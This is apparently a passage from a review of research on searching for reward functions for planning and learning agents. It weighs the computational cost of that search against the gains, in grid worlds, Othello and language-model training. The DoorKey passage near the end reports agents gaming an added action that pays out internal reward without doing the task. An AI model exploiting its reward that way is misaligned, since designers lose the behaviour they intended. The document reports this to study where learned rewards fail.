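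The critic is a learning agent whose actions are reward functions and whose own reward is the designer's objective. The researchers tried several kinds of critic. One, AtEase, treats each reward function in a finite list as an arm of a slot machine. It has to keep each choice for a while before judging it, because a reward function may take many steps to show its effect and also determines the state in which the next one starts. Another, PGRD, gradually adjusts the reward weights. A third uses Q-learning to choose different reward functions in different states.

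Bratman and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent using AtEase will very probably come to score almost as well as if it had had the best reward on the list from the start. The number of steps this takes is polynomial in quantities such as the size of the world. The guarantee compares two agents with the same actor, so it does not establish whether a conventional agent with a deeper planner would do better.

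No rule fixes how much computation the actor and the critic each get. The designer chooses the actor's planning depth and number of sampled paths, and the critic needs additional computation. In Othello, an actor with depth 25 and 500 paths needed nearly twice as much time per decision with its critic as without. The search also lowers the agent's score, because the score includes the steps the agent took under poor reward functions.

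### Results on a time budget

The first test world was a grid of 15 cells with three corridors. Food worth 1 lay at the end of one corridor and moved to another each time the agent ate it. Every corridor also ended in an unlimited supply of food worth 0.01. A planner that does not look far enough ahead to find the better food can get stuck eating it. The candidate rewards added three features to the objective reward: how recently the agent had visited a state, how often it had tried an action, and its distance from the better food. AtEase chose among 125 combinations of weights for these features, and PGRD could use any weights.

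Over 20,000 steps, the nested agents did better than conventional agents when the time limit was below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. Above that, conventional agents had time to plan far enough ahead, and at depth 11 they behaved optimally. The table gives the results for all the worlds.

| World | Planner | Where the nested agent did better |
|---|---|---|
| Three corridors | Full search | Below 0.22 ms per decision |
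| Larger corridors with pits, model given | UCT | Below 8 ms |
| Larger corridors with pits, model learned | UCT | At every budget tested |
| Corridors with dark rooms, faulty model given | UCT | Below 2 ms |
| Corridors with dark rooms, faulty model learned | UCT | At every budget tested |
| Taxi, model given | Sampled planning with learned values | Below 4 ms, with the Q-learning critic |
| Taxi, model learned | Sampled planning with learned values | It did poorly |
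| Othello, two board sizes | UCT | At equal time per decision |

In the taxi world, the agent has to pick up a passenger at one of four places and deliver them to another. Most of the candidate rewards favored a single location of the taxi or the passenger. The Q-learning critic used them as a series of subgoals, but AtEase had to use one reward for all states, and no single reward helped much. When the actor also had to learn its model, the Q-learning critic failed too. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it failed because the same reward led to different behavior as the actor's model changed.

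The Othello result shows that the method can work beyond small grids. An actor that searched fewer and shallower paths, together with its critic, did better than a conventional agent that used the same time to search more. The critic adjusted 64 weights, one for each square. Each agent played 12 trials of 30,000 games against a UCT player with depth 20 and 100 paths.

These experiments count the time spent searching for a reward, but the comparison still favors the nested agents. The time budget excludes the work Bratman and colleagues did beforehand to choose the features and the critics' learning settings. The conventional agents could use extra time only to plan deeper or over more paths. They had no leaf evaluation, although a designer could have used the distance to the food as one without any search. When the agents had to learn a model, the conventional ones explored only by taking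 a random action one step in ten. The researchers attribute part of the nested agents' lead there to better exploration, which a fixed exploration bonus might also have provided.

Strong mitigation is always relative to a family of agents. The first world has at most 45 combinations of location and food, so a designer who knows its rules could compute the best policy once and store it. An agent that used the stored policy would need almost no time per decision, and neither of the other agents could beat it at any budget.

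### Spreading the cost over many lifetimes

Bratman and colleagues note that weak mitigation can also be worthwhile if the designer uses the reward for long enough. If a search uses K units of computation and the reward saves s units per lifetime, the total saved equals the computation used by the search after K/s lifetimes.

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for rewards for agents that learn to use keys, doors and boxes in small grid worlds. Each candidate reward consisted of 12 numbers that determined how much the agent earned for seeing something new, picking up or dropping an object, or changing a door or box. CMA-ES, a method that concentrates on promising regions, tried 120 candidates, and a random search tried another 120. Including repeat tests of the finalists, each search took 780 training runs of about 2 million steps, or about 1.56 billion steps.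 Together, the two searches cost about $22 in computing.

In DoorKey, one of the two worlds used in the search, the median run with the CMA-ES reward first solved the task after 450,000 steps. The table compares this with three alternatives that needed no new search.

| Alternative | Median steps to first solution | Saving per run | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective reward alone | Over 2,000,000 | At least 1,550,000 | At most about 1,000 |
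| Standard novelty bonus | 860,000 | 410,000 | About 3,800 |
| Earlier hand-designed reward | 310,000 | None | Never |

For a designer who needs only one trained agent, searching would use more computation than it saves. The number of runs needed to break even depends heavily on which reward the designer would otherwise use. A smaller search might have been enough. In the final tests on the two worlds used in the search, there was no clear difference between the reward from CMA-ES and the one from random search. Metoyer suggests that only four yes-or-no choices may have mattered, in which case about one random candidate in 16 would get them all right. If 30 candidates had been enough, with the same repeat tests, the break-even point against the objective reward would fall to about 310 runs. Cutting the repeat tests would be risky, though, because all three CMA-ES finalists did worse in new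 runs, by 0.10 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Comparing step counts doesn't account for cases where agents can't solve the task with the objective reward. In UnlockPickup, the other world used in the search, none of 20 agents solved the task within 2 million steps with the objective reward, while 8 of 20 did with the CMA-ES reward. Metoyer did not test whether an agent with the objective reward would have solved it if given the 1.56 billion steps that the search used.

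Computing the reward can also take time in every lifetime. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) measured this time for agents that operate graphical interfaces. A round of training took 167 seconds with a reward based only on the outcome, 188 seconds with the paper's reward for reaching milestones, and 388 seconds with a reward that probably required a large model to check every step. Compared with the outcome-only reward, the milestone reward saves time only if training needs fewer than 89 percent as many rounds, and step-by-step checking only if it needs fewer than 43 percent as many.

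### Why search for a reward and not a policy

In his thesis, Sorg asks why a designer should build a reward-maximizing agent, since even the best one cannot outperform Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal program.

Sorg first answers that restricting the search to such agents excludes no behavior. The proof that a table of rewards can produce any policy extends to policies that depend on the agent's whole history. This does not make the reward easier to find than the policy. Sorg points out that it also lets a designer move all the agent's computation into the reward, so a fair comparison has to include the computation the reward requires.

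His second answer is that a reward can be more or less specific. A reward can prescribe every action, but finding it then takes as much work as finding the policy. A reward of 1 for reaching a goal leaves the whole route to the agent. Most of the successful rewards in these experiments lie in between. The recency bonus has one weight but affects every choice, including choices in states that never came up in the search, because the planner works out which actions to take. A policy stored as a table has no entry for such states, but a policy or leaf evaluation with few parameters can cover them too, so having few weights is not an advantage unique to rewards.

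Sorg also expects rewards to carry over to new worlds better than policies do, because the agent combines them with its own model of the new world. The transfer between Dark Room and Windy is consistent with this, but those worlds were very similar. The disadvantage of a reward is that the agent must compute its behavior from it each time, through planning or learning, whereas it can use a stored policy immediately.

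### Reuse in a changed agent or world

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* provides better evidence that designers can reuse rewards. The researchers learned a reward by training policy-gradient agents, then gave it to Q-learners and to agents that could also move diagonally. The reward helped both because it depended on what happened in the world, not on which action the agent took.

Metoyer tested his rewards in a third environment, KeyCorridor, which the search had not used. The success rate averaged over training was 0.457 with the CMA-ES reward, 0.064 with the novelty bonus and 0.004 with the objective reward alone. The earlier hand-designed reward reached 0.768, but there its rewards for picking up objects and opening doors applied only to the key and the locked door.

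He then added an action to DoorKey that gave the agent all the remaining internal reward without requiring it to do anything useful. Average success with the CMA-ES reward fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents with the objective reward alone had averaged in the original DoorKey. The search had never included this action, so the guarantee for optimal internal rewards did not cover it.

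A reward can also become harmful when the agent improves. The best reward for the agent that could not see its worm had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on the recency bonus. Suppose the designer lets this agent see the worm but keeps the reward. An action last taken 20 steps ago earns a bonus of 0.94, and one taken two steps ago earns 0.49. The difference is about three times the reward for eating, so the agent may take a detour through places it hasn't visited recently when the direct path to a visible worm would retrace its steps. With the objective reward and enough planning depth, it would take the direct path.

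People who tune rewards by hand run a similar risk. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards and found evidence of overfitting.

Designers would save a lot of computation if they could search for a reward with a small agent and then use it to train a large one. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) proposes this for language models but does not test it. Its search took between 40 and 128 training runs before the final one. Halving the number of candidates per round halved the computation without reducing performance on a set of school mathematics problems.

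### Recent comparisons at equal computation

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 give plain training on the objective as much computation as the reward search and final training combined, which is the comparison that strong mitigation requires. Metoyer gave training on the objective reward only as much computation as the final run. *LLM-ALSO* (2026), in which a language model designs shaping rewards for groups of agents, gives all its reward-search methods the same initial search budget. The search trains six candidates for 850,000 steps each, 5.1 million in total, but the agents trained on the objective reward get none of these steps.

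Reward searches have become affordable. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested 50 rewards in about 40 hours on a single graphics card. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), five searches over rewards and observations took 11.4 hours and cost $17.50 in language-model fees. A low price makes a search easier to justify, but the same money could instead pay for more ordinary training.

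Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, come closer to an equal comparison. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics with several kinds of reward, using about the same number of arithmetic operations for each, including those needed to compute the reward. The best run rewarded only for correct final answers solved 70.8 percent of the 500 test problems at the first attempt. The best run rewarded by a 7-billion-parameter model that scored the reasoning steps solved 71.4 percent. The difference is three problems and could easily be chance. Wilhelm and Kao also don't count the computation used to train the scoring model.

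*What Fundamental Structure in Reward Functions Enables Efficient Sparse-Reward Learning?* (2025) compared its method, which learns a structured reward, with standard learners given the same number of environment steps and training updates. On Atari games, the method scored 1.42 ± 0.13 against 1.25 ± 0.11 on a scale relative to human play, so the ranges overlap. Matching steps and updates also doesn't account for any extra computation within each step.

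Theorists now study this nested structure, an outer search for a reward with an inner search for a policy, under the name bilevel reinforcement learning. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) aims to reduce the experience that such a search needs. But it evaluates each reward by a policy that is optimal for that reward, whereas the agents of Bratman and colleagues needed a changed reward because they could not find optimal policies.
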